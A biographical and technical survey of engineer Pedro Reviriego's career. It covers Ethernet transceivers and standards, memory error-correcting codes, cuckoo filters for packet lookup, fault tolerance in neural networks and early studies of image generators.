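# Pedro Reviriego: career and research, from reliable hardware to generative AI

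## Education, industry work and university posts

Pedro Reviriego Vasallo is a Spanish telecommunications engineer who has been a full professor at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid (UPM) since April 2025. He designed Ethernet chips in industry before he became a full-time academic. He has since researched fault tolerance (how a system keeps giving correct results when parts fail or data become corrupted) and packet processing (the work a switch or router does on each unit of network traffic, such as looking up where to send it). Most recently, he has studied generative AI, models that learn from examples to produce new text, images or other content.

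In his CV, Reviriego lists a degree in telecommunications engineering (1994) and a doctorate (1997), both from UPM. He then spent three years in the research and development department of Teldat, a Spanish maker of routers, and in 2000 moved to the start-up Massana as a principal engineer.

### Massana and its successors

Researchers from University College Dublin founded Massana in 1996 to design chips for fast Ethernet, the technology that connects most computers to wired local networks. The company was based in Palo Alto and had design centres in Dublin and Madrid, according to Converge Digest (2003). The Madrid centre explains how an engineer working in Spain came to join what the Irish press treated as a Dublin company.

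From 2003 to 2007 Reviriego worked mostly for Agere Systems, and for LSI at most in the last months, though his CV gives the employer as "LSI/Broadcom". Neither company was part of Broadcom at the time. Agere, formerly the microelectronics division of AT&T, bought Massana in August 2003, and the meeting index of the IEEE 802.3an Task Force (2005) still lists Reviriego at Agere in January 2005. LSI completed its merger with Agere on 2 April 2007, the year he left. Avago bought LSI in 2014, as StorageNewsletter's *Avago Completes Acquisition of LSI* (2014) records, and took the name Broadcom in 2016 when it bought the older company of that name, according to StorageReview (2016). Biographies differ on whether the post began in 2003 or 2004. The CV gives 2003, and puts a visiting professorship at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid in the same year.

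The CV gives Massana's sale price as $35 million, but Agere Systems (2003) valued the deal at about $26.2 million in shares. The CV's figure may come from the amount Massana had raised from investors, which The Irish Times' *Tech firm Massana sold in deal worth $26m* gives as almost $35 million.

Reviriego also writes that his was the first European team to develop a 1 Gb/s Ethernet transceiver, that Intel licensed and sold the design, and that it went into tens of millions of devices. His CV is the only source for the Intel licence and the sales figure. When Agere announced that it was buying Massana, it described the company as one of the few in the world with a working chip of this kind, but as the buyer Agere was not a neutral source. Massana's investors got back less than they had put in, so if the design did sell that well, the sales came too late to benefit them.

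### Cancelling interference at 1 Gb/s

An Ethernet transceiver is the chip at each end of a network cable that turns bits into voltages and incoming voltages back into bits. This is hard at 1 Gb/s over ordinary copper cable, for reasons Thompson (1997) outlined in *How 1000BASE-T Works* for the committee then writing the standard. The cable holds four twisted pairs of wires. Each pair carries 250 Mb/s in both directions at once, so a transceiver has to receive on the same wires it transmits on.

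The incoming signal is weak because it loses about 20 dB at 62 MHz over 100 metres of cable, which leaves a hundredth of its power. It is also mixed with reflections of the chip's own, much stronger transmission (echo) and leakage from the other three pairs (crosstalk). A circuit called a hybrid removes most of the echo, and digital filters have to remove the rest.

They can do so because the chip has an exact record of everything it sends. Write x(n) for the symbol it transmits at step n. The filter forms an estimate of the echo from recent symbols,

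y(n) = c₀x(n) + c₁x(n−1) + … + c_N x(n−N),

and subtracts it from the received signal r(n), leaving e(n) = r(n) − y(n). The coefficients c describe how strongly, and after what delay, this particular cable returns the signal. Nobody knows them in advance. The filter therefore starts with a guess and keeps adjusting the coefficients in whichever direction makes e² smaller on average. The data from the far end bear no relation to the data the chip is sending, so this adjustment removes the echo and leaves the wanted signal alone.

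The same method cancels crosstalk, using the symbols sent on a neighbouring pair as the input. Each pair needs one echo canceller and three crosstalk cancellers, so the whole chip needs four echo cancellers and twelve crosstalk cancellers, all running 125 million times a second. In *802.3ab A Tutorial Presentation*, Mick, DiMinico and colleagues estimate that such a receiver is about eight times as complex as a 100 Mb/s one. According to the CV, Reviriego led the design of these cancellation algorithms at Massana.

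### The 10 Gb/s standard

The next standard, IEEE 802.3an, raised the speed of Ethernet over copper tenfold, to 10 Gb/s. The 802.3 group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes the Ethernet standards, developed it, and Reviriego took part for Agere. His contributions concerned a different kind of interference, in which each symbol sent down a cable leaves a tail that overlaps the symbols behind it. A 1 Gb/s receiver subtracts the tails of symbols it has already decoded, but if it decodes one wrongly, the error affects the symbols that follow.

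Precoding avoids this by moving the subtraction to the transmitter. The IEEE 802.3an Task Force's *Multi-Vendor Agreement on Precoder Proposal* (2004) describes the earlier symbols there as "known, not estimated". The transmitter subtracts each tail before the cable produces it, and wraps any value that grows too large back into a fixed range. The receiver undoes the wrapping. The transmitter's coefficients must match the cable, but only the receiver at the far end can measure how the signal arrives.

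An editor's report to the IEEE (2005) shows that the plan in February 2005 was to choose the coefficients from a short predetermined list. Reviriego and Molina (2005) had objected the month before, in *Drawbacks of Fixed THP Coefficients*, that any fixed set suits only one combination of cable, noise and receiver design. (THP stands for Tomlinson–Harashima precoding.) They calculated that coefficients meant for a different receiver design would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by 0.48 to 0.87 dB, and that coefficients that ignored the actual shape of the noise would reduce it by 1.29 to 2.29 dB. A loss of 2.29 dB is equivalent to noise about 1.7 times as strong. They proposed letting the receiver send coefficients back to the transmitter.

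A couple of decibels mattered because the standard had so little margin. In March, Kota, Reviriego and colleagues (2005), in *Programmable THP Analysis and Implementation*, simulated cables under several kinds of noise from neighbouring links. In one case, the best possible precoder exceeded what the link needed by 0.7 dB, while the two families of fixed coefficients fell 0.5 and 0.7 dB short. A programmable filter could need three times the logic of a fixed one, but the draft already contained fifteen fixed filters, and Kota and colleagues found that six-bit coefficients were precise enough for one of the two filter types.

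By May the idea had broad backing. McClellan (2005), who worked for a rival firm, Solarflare, asked in *10GBASE-T Programmable THP Proposal* for mandatory support of sixteen programmable coefficients on each wire pair. Reviriego comes first in the list of eight supporters, which also includes engineers from Intel and Texas Instruments. The exchange of coefficients was in the draft by July, when Reviriego was correcting its details. In the IEEE 802.3an Task Force's *IEEE P802.3an/D2.1 Comments*, he points out that the text set no deadline for the first exchange, which could therefore take up some of the half second reserved for final training. Booth (2006) reports in *IEEE 802.3an (10GBASE-T) Final Task Force Report* that the IEEE standards board approved 802.3an on 8 June 2006. In the resulting design, as Ungerboeck (2006) describes in *10GBASE-T*, the receiver works out its feedback filters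 during start-up, and the transmitter then takes them over.

Reviriego's CV describes him as Agere's leading contributor to the standard. The committee's papers are consistent with this, and show that he and engineers from several competitors argued early for a change that the task force later made.

### Energy Efficient Ethernet

Reviriego returned to academia in 2007 as an associate professor at the Universidad Antonio de Nebrija in Madrid, where he stayed until 2018. His first main subject there, the energy use of Ethernet, grew out of the chips he had been designing. Ethernet transceivers then ran at full power whether or not there was data to send. The IEEE began work on the problem in 2006 and approved a standard, IEEE 802.3az or Energy Efficient Ethernet, on 30 September 2010. Christensen, Reviriego and colleagues, including Bruce Nordman and Mike Bennett of the Lawrence Berkeley National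 Laboratory, describe its history in *IEEE 802.3az* (2010).

The mechanism is simple. When a link has no more frames (Ethernet's units of data) to send, the transceivers switch to a low-power mode, which takes a certain sleep time. They then stay quiet, apart from short periodic signals that keep the receivers adjusted to the cable. When a new frame turns up, it has to wait for a wake time before it can go out. Reviriego, Christensen and colleagues (2011), in *An Initial Evaluation of Energy Efficient Ethernet*, list the minimum times in the standard:

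| Link speed | Wake (µs) | Sleep (µs) | Sending a 1,500-byte frame (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s | 30 | 200 | 120 |
| 1 Gb/s | 16 | 182 | 12 |
| 10 Gb/s | 4.48 | 2.88 | 1.2 |

To send one frame, the 1 Gb/s link takes 16 µs to wake, 12 µs to transmit and 182 µs to go back to sleep, so it spends less than 6% of the total 210 µs moving data. If a frame arrives every 200 µs, the link uses only 6% of its capacity but never reaches the low-power mode, because each new frame arrives before the link has finished going to sleep.

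Coalescing means holding frames back and sending them in a group. If the same link waits for ten frames, it wakes once, transmits for 120 µs and goes to sleep once. This takes 318 µs in every 2,000 µs, so the link can stay in low power about 84% of the time. However, coalescing delays frames. The first frame in each group waits about 1.8 milliseconds for nine more to arrive, when it would otherwise have left almost at once.

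*Performance Evaluation of Energy Efficient Ethernet* (2009), a simulation study Reviriego wrote with Hernández, Larrabeiti and Maestro, appeared a year before the standard was final. According to its abstract, waking the link and putting it to sleep used most of the energy in many cases. For the 2011 evaluation, Reviriego and colleagues tested this on real hardware. They connected two desktop computers through Realtek network cards and measured the current each card drew.

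With no traffic at 1 Gb/s, the new mode cut a card's consumption from 525 to 152 milliwatts, a saving of 71%. At full load it made almost no difference (541 against 535 milliwatts), as expected for a link with no idle time. When the computers exchanged small packets every 200 µs, a load of only 1%, the card still drew 512 milliwatts, against 531 with the mode off. In a file transfer at limited speed, the saving had almost disappeared once the load reached 6%, which for full-size frames also means one frame every 200 µs. The saving therefore depends far more on the gap between frames than on the amount of data.

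The cards all came from one manufacturer, and evenly spaced traffic is close to the worst case. The cards also couldn't coalesce frames, so Reviriego and colleagues could only recommend trying that next. Applying their power figures to the ten-frame example above gives a calculated average of a little over 210 milliwatts for the card. They also expected better savings at 10 Gb/s, where the transitions are much shorter.

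*Dynamic EEE Coalescing* (2019) addresses how long to hold frames back. It presents methods that adjust the sleeping periods to the traffic so that the average delay stays near a chosen value. In most cases, it recommends a timer rather than a frame count, because a timer also limits the longest wait.

Reviriego reports two Google Research Awards for this work, and other documents support this. The 2011 evaluation acknowledges one. Maestro lists another, on "burst coalescing", in *Curriculum Vitae* (2023); Nebrija and the University of South Florida held it from December 2011 to December 2012. Reviriego also states in his CV that hundreds of millions of devices now use the standard.

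### Ethernet in space, and the move to UPM

At Nebrija he also returned to transceiver design through SEPHY (Space Ethernet Physical Layer Transceiver), a European Union project that ran from May 2015 to December 2018 to build a European Ethernet transceiver for spacecraft. The Spanish company Arquimea coordinated it, and the partners included Thales Alenia, Atmel and TTTech. Reviriego worked on the architecture and algorithms, and he reports that the team built and tested the chip successfully. The space work has continued with a switch that the US company Ecliptic Enterprises is developing.

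At Nebrija, his other major subject was protecting memories against the bit flips that radiation can cause in space electronics. He also worked on lookup tables for switches made by Mellanox, now part of NVIDIA, and directed the university's doctoral programme for more than four years.

From 2018 to 2022 he was a visiting professor at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, and in 2022 he joined UPM as an associate professor. The *Resolución de 10 de abril de 2025*, published on 24 April 2025 in Spain's official gazette, the Boletín Oficial del Estado, appointed him to a chair in telematics engineering, the field of computer networks and their services. According to his CV, the post began on 25 April.

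In the same CV he describes his research as "completely focused on LLMs and generative AI", including work on the psychology of language with Marc Brysbaert of Ghent University. That is a slight exaggeration. The publication list that Consorcio Madroño, a consortium of Madrid universities, keeps for him consists largely of language-model papers by 2026, but it also includes a January 2026 paper on errors in nanoscale memories and an advisory project, begun in 2025, on an Ethernet switch for space.

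## Error-correcting codes for memories and lookup tables for packets

A memory cell holds its bit as a small electric charge or voltage. A particle of radiation that crosses the chip frees charge along its path, and if enough of it collects in one cell, the bit flips. This is a soft error, meaning that the circuit still works and the next write to the cell corrects the error. Until then, every read returns a wrong value that looks like any other. If the top bit of a 32-bit counter flips, a count of 5 becomes 2,147,483,653.

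An error-correcting code protects each word (the group of bits that a memory reads or writes at once) with some extra bits. The hardware sets the extra bits so that certain groups of bits in the word, called parity checks, each contain an even number of ones. If a group has an odd number of ones when the memory reads the word back, the check fails, and at least one bit in the group must have flipped. The checks overlap, and each bit belongs to a different combination of them, so the combination of failed checks can identify a single flipped bit.

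### Deciding each bit by majority

Much of Reviriego's work on memories uses codes that a very simple circuit can decode. The smallest code in one such family, the difference-set codes, has seven bits, of which three are data. *Iterative Threshold Decoding Of High Rates* uses it as an example, with the bits numbered differently. Bit 0 belongs to three checks, and every other bit appears in exactly one of those three. The decoder changes bit 0 if most of them fail:

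| Check | Bit 0 flips | Bit 4 flips | Bits 1 and 2 flip | Bits 4 and 5 flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits 0, 1, 3 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Bits 0, 2, 6 | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Bits 0, 4, 5 | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Result for bit 0 | Corrected | Left alone | Wrongly changed | Left alone |

A single flipped bit never misleads the decoder, but two can. The code therefore corrects one error per word.

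The checks come from the numbers 0, 1 and 3. Around a circle of seven positions, the distances between these numbers are 1 to 6, each occurring exactly once. Moving the set along one position at a time gives seven checks, and any two bits share exactly one of them. *Difference-Set Cyclic Codes* (1966) defines the general case, in which a set of *l* numbers with the same distance property gives a word of *l*(*l* − 1) + 1 bits. Each bit belongs to *l* checks, and majority decoding can correct up to *l*/2 errors, rounded down. Nine numbers give a 73-bit word with 45 data bits, in which the decoder can correct four errors.

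That protection takes 28 check bits in the 73-bit code, whereas the standard code for memories, which corrects one error and detects two, needs only 8 for 64 bits of data. In large memories, the cells that hold check bits take up most of the extra area, as Reviriego Vasallo, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Two bit overlap*. That paper presents another class of majority-decodable codes, which correct two errors. Another drawback of difference-set codes is that there are few of them, which limits designers' choice of word length. They are attractive because their decoder is simple. The 1966 paper presents them as about as powerful as the best general family of codes then available and much simpler to implement.

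### Stopping early

The decoder is simple because all bits can share one circuit. The hardware decides bit 0, rotates the word by one position, decides bit 1 with the same circuit, and so on. A 73-bit word therefore takes 73 clock cycles. This is a serious drawback for a memory, because the delay affects every read even though nearly all words contain no error.

In *Efficient Majority Logic Fault Detection With Difference-Set Codes for Memory Applications*, Liu, Reviriego and Maestro (2012) proposed using the first few decoding cycles to test for errors. If no check fails in those cycles, the decoder stops and the memory delivers the word. Otherwise, decoding continues to the end. The majority circuit also detects the errors, so the method adds very little hardware and little power consumption.

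A few cycles reveal so much because of how the code is structured. Together, the checks on bit 0 cover all the other bits, so a single flip anywhere makes at least one check fail in the first cycle. Two flips can cancel out if they fall in the same check, as bits 4 and 5 do in the table. But in the next cycle the decoder uses the checks on bit 1, which are (0, 1, 3), (1, 2, 4) and (1, 5, 6), and the last two fail.

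No pair of flips can go undetected for three cycles in a difference-set code of any size. Two flips could do so only if both were in a check that also contains bits 0, 1 and 2. No such check exists, because it would contain the distance 1 twice, and each distance occurs only once in the set. A 73-bit decoder that stops after three clean cycles would process an error-free word in about 4% of the full decoding time.

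Stopping early is risky with larger numbers of errors, because if they go undetected in the first few cycles, the memory delivers a corrupted word, even if full decoding would have repaired it. Reviriego, Maestro and Flanagan (2013) extended the method to a related family of codes in *Error Detection in Majority Logic Decoding of Euclidean Geometry Low Density Parity Check Codes*. They ran extensive simulations to estimate the probability of detection for different word sizes and numbers of errors, and concluded that the method also works for these codes.

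Decoders can also make wrong corrections, as in the table's third case. To address this, Reviriego, Flanagan and colleagues (2012) described decoders that detect one error more than they can correct in *Error-Detection Enhanced Decoding of Difference Set Codes for Memory Applications*. These decoders can't repair a word with that extra error, but they can report that it is bad.

In his CV, Reviriego says he introduced difference-set codes to memory protection. The codes were already more than forty years old, and his contribution was to make them fast enough to consider for this use.

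### When neighbouring bits flip together

In older chips, a particle usually upset only one cell. As transistors shrank, cells moved closer together, and the charge from one particle could spread over several. In *Implementing triple adjacent Error Correction in double error correction Orthogonal Latin Squares Codes* (2013), Reviriego, Liu and colleagues described these multiple-cell upsets as increasingly common and expected the number of affected cells to grow. A code that corrects one bit per word fails if two of the affected cells belong to the same word.

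One remedy is interleaving, which spreads each word's bits apart on the chip. Suppose a row holds four words, A to D. The designer puts the first bits of A, B, C and D side by side, then their second bits, and so on. A particle that flips three neighbouring cells then causes one error in each of three words, and an ordinary single-error-correcting code can repair all three.

Interleaving constrains the design of the memory, though, and can make it much more expensive. It also doesn't protect against two separate particles hitting the same word before the first error is corrected. *Reliability of Error Correction Codes Against Multiple Events by Accumulation* examines this limit. Reviriego's work on interleaving includes a paper on how far apart to place the bits of a word.

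The other remedy is a code that corrects errors in adjacent bits. Such codes need fewer check bits than codes for arbitrary errors because they have fewer cases to tell apart. A 72-bit word has 2,556 possible pairs of bits but only 71 adjacent pairs. Each error a code can correct needs its own pattern of failed checks, so correcting every single and double error takes at least 12 check bits, while 8 could be enough for single errors and adjacent pairs.

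Some existing codes can already correct double errors in adjacent bits. If bits 4 and 5 flip in the seven-bit code, four of its seven checks fail. The same four fail if bits 1 and 3 flip, or bits 2 and 6. The checks can't distinguish these three cases, but only bits 4 and 5 are adjacent. A decoder that assumes double errors are adjacent can therefore repair the word, and this works for every adjacent pair in the code. If two non-adjacent bits flip, the same decoder changes the wrong pair and adds more errors.

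*Multiple Cell Upset Correction in Memories Using Difference Set Codes* (Reviriego, Flanagan and colleagues, 2012) exploits the fact that the errors are close together in larger codes of this family. Reviriego and colleagues did similar work on orthogonal Latin square codes, another family suited to majority decoding. A 2013 paper extends codes that correct any two errors so that they also correct three adjacent ones. *A Class of SEC-DED-DAEC Codes Derived From Orthogonal Latin Square Codes* (Reviriego, Pontarelli and colleagues) presents codes that correct single errors and adjacent pairs and detect other double errors. Consorcio Madroño's list of his publications includes a more recent conference paper, from 2025, on codes for adjacent pairs.

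### Cuckoo hashing and fingerprints

Reviriego's research on packet processing also concerns small, fast memories, but here the difficulty is finding an item in time. According to his CV, current switch chips have a capacity of more than 50 Tb/s. With 1,500-byte packets, that is about four billion packets a second, each of which may need several lookups.

A hash function turns a key, such as a network address, into a number used as a position in a table, but two keys may get the same position. Rasmus Pagh and Flemming Rodler invented cuckoo hashing, which gives each key a few possible positions. Pagh later worked with Reviriego.

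In a version with four tables, a key *x* can go in cell h₁(*x*) of the first table, h₂(*x*) of the second, h₃(*x*) of the third or h₄(*x*) of the fourth. To look it up, the switch reads only those four cells. If the tables are in separate memories, it can read all four at once.

Inserting a key takes more work. If one of its four cells is free, the key goes there. If all are full, it replaces the key in one of them, chosen at random. The displaced key then moves to one of its own alternative cells, which may displace another key. This process usually ends quickly. A structure with four tables of one cell per position can fill over 97% of its cells before insertions start to fail.

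Full keys take up a lot of fast memory, so a cuckoo filter stores only a fingerprint of each key, a short number computed by another hash function. The result is an approximate membership filter. It never misses a key in the set, but it sometimes reports a key that isn't there (a false positive) because a stored key has the same fingerprint. A 12-bit fingerprint has 4,096 possible values, and each lookup compares the key's fingerprint with at most four stored ones, so the chance of a false positive for a key outside the set is at most about 4/4,096, or 0.1%.

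Such a filter works well in front of a larger, slower memory that holds the full keys. Suppose a switch must inspect every packet from a list of restricted sources. If the filter finds no match, the packet continues at once. If it finds one, the switch checks the full keys in the slower memory, so a false positive delays the packet but doesn't lead to a wrong decision.

### The Adaptive Cuckoo Filter

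Network traffic is largely repetitive. A flow is a series of packets with the same addresses, port numbers and protocol, so they all produce the same lookup. If an ordinary filter returns a false positive for the first packet of a flow, it does the same for every later one.

*Adaptive Cuckoo Filters* (Mitzenmacher, Pontarelli and Reviriego, 2017) therefore distinguishes the false-positive probability, which applies to a key that has not been looked up before, from the false-positive rate over actual traffic. The largest flow in one of the paper's traffic recordings had 130,675 of about 18.5 million packets. With 16-bit fingerprints, the probability of a false positive for that flow is only about 0.006%. But if one occurs, an ordinary filter repeats it for every packet in the flow, which is enough to produce a false-positive rate of 0.7%.

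Their filter removes a false positive after it happens. The slow memory holds the full keys in a cuckoo table with the same layout as the filter, so each fingerprint and its full key occupy matching cells. When a fingerprint matches, the switch reads the corresponding full key. If that key differs from the packet's, the match is a false positive, and the switch gives the stored key that caused it a new fingerprint.

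Mitzenmacher and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One reserves a selector bit in each cell to record which of two hash functions produced the fingerprint. After a false positive, the switch changes the bit, computes the other fingerprint from the full key and writes it to the cell. Later searches read the selector bit first, so they still find the stored key. The packet that caused the trouble will match the new 11-bit fingerprint only once in 2,048 cases. (More selector bits give more alternatives, but leave fewer bits for the fingerprint.)

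The other method uses two tables with four cells at each position, and each of the four cells has its own hash function. The switch exchanges two keys within the group of four, which gives both keys new fingerprints. This needs no selector bit, but a search compares eight fingerprints instead of four. With either method, a false positive on a flow's first packet is about twice as likely as in the ordinary four-table filter with the same number of bits per cell. The adaptive filter has fewer false positives overall only if it avoids enough of them on later packets.

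Whether they do depends on how many outside flows share each cell. If *ζ* flows check a cell and its fingerprints have *a* bits, the chance that none of them collides with a given fingerprint is about e^(−*μ*), where *μ* = *ζ*/2^*a*. With one selector bit, a cell never settles if both of its fingerprints collide with some flow, which has probability (1 − e^(−*μ*))². The table applies these formulas to a filter that is 95% full and faces 100 outside flows for every stored key:

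| Bits per cell | First-packet false positives, ordinary filter | First-packet false positives, adaptive filter | Cells that never settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 90% |
| 12 | 0.09% | 0.19% | 3% |
| 16 | 0.006% | 0.012% | 0.01% |

Simulations with 131,072 cells agreed with this. In each simulation, outside flows averaged 10, 100 or 1,000 packets, and there were between 1 and 100 outside flows for every stored key. With 12 or 16 bits per cell, the adaptive filters always had a lower false-positive rate than the ordinary one, by several orders of magnitude when outside flows were few and long. With 8 bits, they did better only when there were few outside flows. When there were many, the cells kept switching between fingerprints that all collided with some outside flow. The version that exchanges keys did better than the one with selector bits in almost every case.

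The adaptive filters did even better on real traffic. Mitzenmacher and colleagues replayed three 60-second recordings from 2014, of 14.6 to 37.4 million packets each, and the best adaptive versions beat the ordinary filter at all three sizes, including 8 bits. They attribute this to the uneven length of real flows. Suppose a 1,000-packet flow collides with one of a cell's fingerprints and a 10-packet flow with the other. The cell switches back and forth, but the short flow ends after ten false positives, and the cell then stays on the fingerprint that only the short flow matched. The cell produces at most 20 false positives in total, whereas an ordinary filter whose fingerprint matched the long flow would produce 1,000.

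The filter, however, needs a matching table that holds the full keys, and the comparison by bits per cell leaves out that table's memory. This is fair where a system keeps the full keys anyway, as with the restricted list. A system that uses a filter to avoid storing the full keys can't use this design, and Mitzenmacher and colleagues say it doesn't replace ordinary filters in general. Insertion is also somewhat more complicated, because every move has to happen in both tables. The researchers expect lookups to be about as fast as before, since the number of memory reads is the same, but they did not build the hardware to measure it.

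A soft error can also make a filter miss a key that is in the set, which an approximate membership filter is supposed to rule out. If radiation flips a bit in a stored fingerprint, for example, a restricted packet can pass without inspection. Reviriego has worked on this overlap between his two subjects. The MaRDI portal's *Pedro Reviriego*, a list of his mathematical and computing papers, includes work on error-tolerant versions of two other compact structures, the Bloom filter (another membership filter) and the count-min sketch (which estimates how often items occur).

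### Patents and contracts with Mellanox

Reviriego reports more than ten research contracts with Mellanox between 2014 and 2022, worth over €250,000 in total, so each was probably small. All concerned algorithms for the company's switches and network cards. He also reports more than twelve US and European patents or applications from this work. Of the seven he lists by number, two end in B2, which marks a granted US patent, and five end in A1, which marks a published application. Some of those five may have led to patents under other numbers.

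The two granted patents are *High-performance bloom filter array* and *Single double cuckoo hash*, both close to his academic work on filters and hashing. Several of the patent applications deal with a harder kind of lookup, in which one rule covers many keys. A router may have one rule for all addresses that begin with 10 and another for those that begin with 10.1, and it must apply the matching rule with the longest prefix. A hash table can't do this directly, because it finds only exact matches.

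Switches often solve the problem with a ternary content-addressable memory (TCAM), which compares a key with every stored rule at the same time and can ignore chosen bits. This parallel comparison takes a lot of chip area and power. One of Reviriego's applications, *Efficient lookup of TCAM-like rules in RAM*, concerns such lookups in ordinary memory, and two others cover caching, which keeps frequently used rules in a faster store. The most recent, published in 2024, uses machine learning to help select hash tables.

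According to his CV, many of his algorithms run in Mellanox's Spectrum switch chips, and others he helped design run in its ConnectX network cards. The CV is the only source for this, and it doesn't list which algorithm went into which product. The Consorcio Madroño page lists no patents for him, most likely because the work was for a company and the page draws on university records.

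## From fault-tolerant machine learning to image generators

A neural network consists largely of stored numbers called weights, and a soft error can corrupt a weight as easily as an entry in a switch's lookup table. Reviriego's papers show that his work on AI began with this problem. In his CV, he dates that work from 2019 and describes it as covering both fault tolerance and the evaluation of generative models. The generative work began in 2022, the year he joined UPM.

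The early papers concerned classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. *Voting margin* (2021), for example, deals with classifiers that find the known examples most similar to a new item and give it the label most of them have. If seven of nine examples agree, one corrupted vote can't change the result, but it could change a five-to-four result.

The standard way to detect a temporary error is to run the computation twice and compare the results, which doubles the time and energy. *Selective Neuron Re-Computation (SNRC) for Error-Tolerant Neural Networks* (Liu, Reviriego Vasallo and Lombardi, 2022) presents a method that uses the structure of the network to identify results that an error could not have changed, and repeats the computation only for the rest. It gives complete protection and avoids more than 60%, and often more than 90%, of the recomputation that comparable methods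 need.

### Using a small model to check a large one

In *Concurrent Classifier Error Detection (CCED) in Large Scale Machine Learning Systems*, Reviriego, Wang and colleagues (2023) accepted incomplete protection in exchange for a method that suits much larger models. They tested it on BERT, a Google model that analyses text, and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. Both models give every possible answer a score. On a normal run, one score is usually high and the rest are near zero. An error big enough to change the answer tends to produce a messier pattern of scores, which a small classifier can learn to recognise.

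In one test, BERT assigned one of six emotions to each sentence. The researchers first ran it normally and recorded the six scores. They then flipped a random bit in the weights, ran BERT again, and kept the new scores if the answer had changed. This gave them 4,000 records, half of them with errors. They trained a random forest (a group of simple decision trees that vote) on some of the records to detect which had errors, and tested it on the rest.

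In use, the forest checks the scores after every run. If it detects an error, the system reloads the weights and repeats the run. A temporary error will be gone by then. The system accepts the second result even if the forest detects an error again.

Designers can choose how sensitive the forest is. At a setting that needlessly repeats 10% of correct runs, it detects 99.3% of the errors that change BERT's answer. The forest takes 0.006 milliseconds and BERT takes 8.4, so nearly all the cost comes from the repeated runs. That is about 10% more computing, compared with 100% for running everything twice. The results for other tasks at the same setting varied:

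| Model and task | Accuracy without errors | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, emotions | 92.1% | 99.3% |
| BERT, answering questions | 70.4% | 99.3% |
| Larger CLIP, CIFAR10 (10 categories) | 95.3% | 99.6% |
| Larger CLIP, CIFAR100 (100 categories) | 73.3% | 98.7% |
| Larger CLIP, mini-imagenet (100 categories) | 84.4% | 95.3% |
| Smaller CLIP, CIFAR10 | 68.7% | 95.4% |
| Smaller CLIP, CIFAR100 | 39.0% | 78.4% |
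| Smaller CLIP, mini-imagenet | 68.1% | 67.8% |

Reviriego and colleagues suggest that the method works better when the main model is accurate, because its normal scores then form a cleaner pattern. This only partly explains the results in the table, since the smaller CLIP is about equally accurate on CIFAR10 and mini-imagenet, but the forest misses under 5% of the errors on one and almost a third on the other.

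The method also doesn't transfer easily to large language models (LLMs). An LLM generates text by choosing each piece of a word from tens of thousands of candidates, so the checker would have to examine far more scores, hundreds of times per answer. *Concurrent Linguistic Error Detection (CLED)* (2024) instead looks for signs of error in the finished text, so it also works when the model's internal values are inaccessible.

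### One critical bit

Reviriego also helped identify which errors damage a model. In *On the Dependability of Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers (BERT)*, Gao, Su and colleagues (2024) injected errors into different parts of BERT and different bits of its weights. They found that each weight has one critical bit, where an error can ruin the model's performance.

The reason lies in how computers store weights. Each weight consists of a sign, a fraction and an exponent, which sets the power of two that the fraction is multiplied by. BERT's weights are all smaller than 1, so the first bit of the exponent is always 0. In the 16-bit format, flipping that bit to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. In the 32-bit format, the same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, and later calculations often exceed the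 largest number the format can hold. BERT then gives the same answer whatever the input.

Errors in the other bits had almost no effect, so protecting one bit per weight would prevent most of the harm. Models with one-bit weights have no exponent to corrupt. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) reports that binary versions of BERT need protection only when more than 5% of the bits are wrong.

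Gao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) applied the same analysis to the image generator Stable Diffusion in *Dependability Evaluation of Stable Diffusion with Soft Errors on the Model Parameters*. This diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps. Without errors, it scored about 30 on a measure of how well a picture matches its description. Flipping the critical bit of a single weight in the first half of the noise-removing network typically lowered the score by 5 to 13 points, and the pictures filled with speckle or blocks of colour. The same error in the middle of the network made almost no difference. The researchers tested only five descriptions, but with 50 random errors for each set of weights.

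*Robustness against Faults in Configuration Memories of FPGA-based LLMs*, which Reviriego co-wrote with Gao, Yuan and colleagues, studies errors in reprogrammable chips that run language models.

### Image generators before ChatGPT

By the time of the Stable Diffusion study, Reviriego had been testing image generators for their own sake for about eighteen months. His first two papers on them date from 13 October and 18 November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

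In the October paper, *Can Artificial Intelligence Reconstruct Ancient Mosaics?*, Moral-Andrés, Merino-Gómez and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's DALL-E 2 pictures of eight damaged mosaics and the prompt "Roman mosaic". They also removed parts of pictures of four well-preserved mosaics to compare the results with the originals. DALL-E 2 continued geometric patterns well, and its version of a floor with a head of Medusa was almost perfect. It did worse with figures. It gave one horse a fifth leg and put clothes on two naked boxers, possibly because of OpenAI's rules on nudity. Fabrizio Lombardi, who worked with Reviriego on fault tolerance, was also a co-author.

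The November paper concerned language. Reviriego and Merino-Gómez (2022), in *Text to Image Generation*, subtitled "Leaving no language behind", gave three generators five simple descriptions, such as "a small kitchen with a low ceiling", in English, Spanish, Basque and Latin. This produced 60 sets of images:

| Generator | Spanish | Basque and Latin |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | Similar to English | Much worse |
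| Craiyon | Similar to English | Some elements right at best, otherwise unrelated |
| Midjourney | Part of the description lost | Unrelated |

Craiyon is a small open-source model trained on about 15 million captioned images, compared with several hundred million for DALL-E 2, so size alone doesn't explain the results in Spanish. The researchers judged the images by eye. They showed only the best image from each run of DALL-E 2 and Craiyon but all four from Midjourney, so the comparison between languages is more reliable than the one between generators.

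Reviriego and Merino-Gómez considered two remedies. Training on captions in every language would need far more data, and many languages have hardly any captioned images. They preferred the second, translating the user's description into English first, because developers can then improve the translator separately. Either way, speakers of minority languages would depend on the quality of machine translation.

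### Training on generated images

Image generators learn from pictures on the Internet, and the pictures they generate end up there too. Ryuichiro Hataya and colleagues had already found that AI-generated images in the training data tend to make a model worse. In *Combining Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Internet*, dated 3 March 2023, Martínez, Hernández, Reviriego and three co-authors asked what happens when this repeats over several generations.

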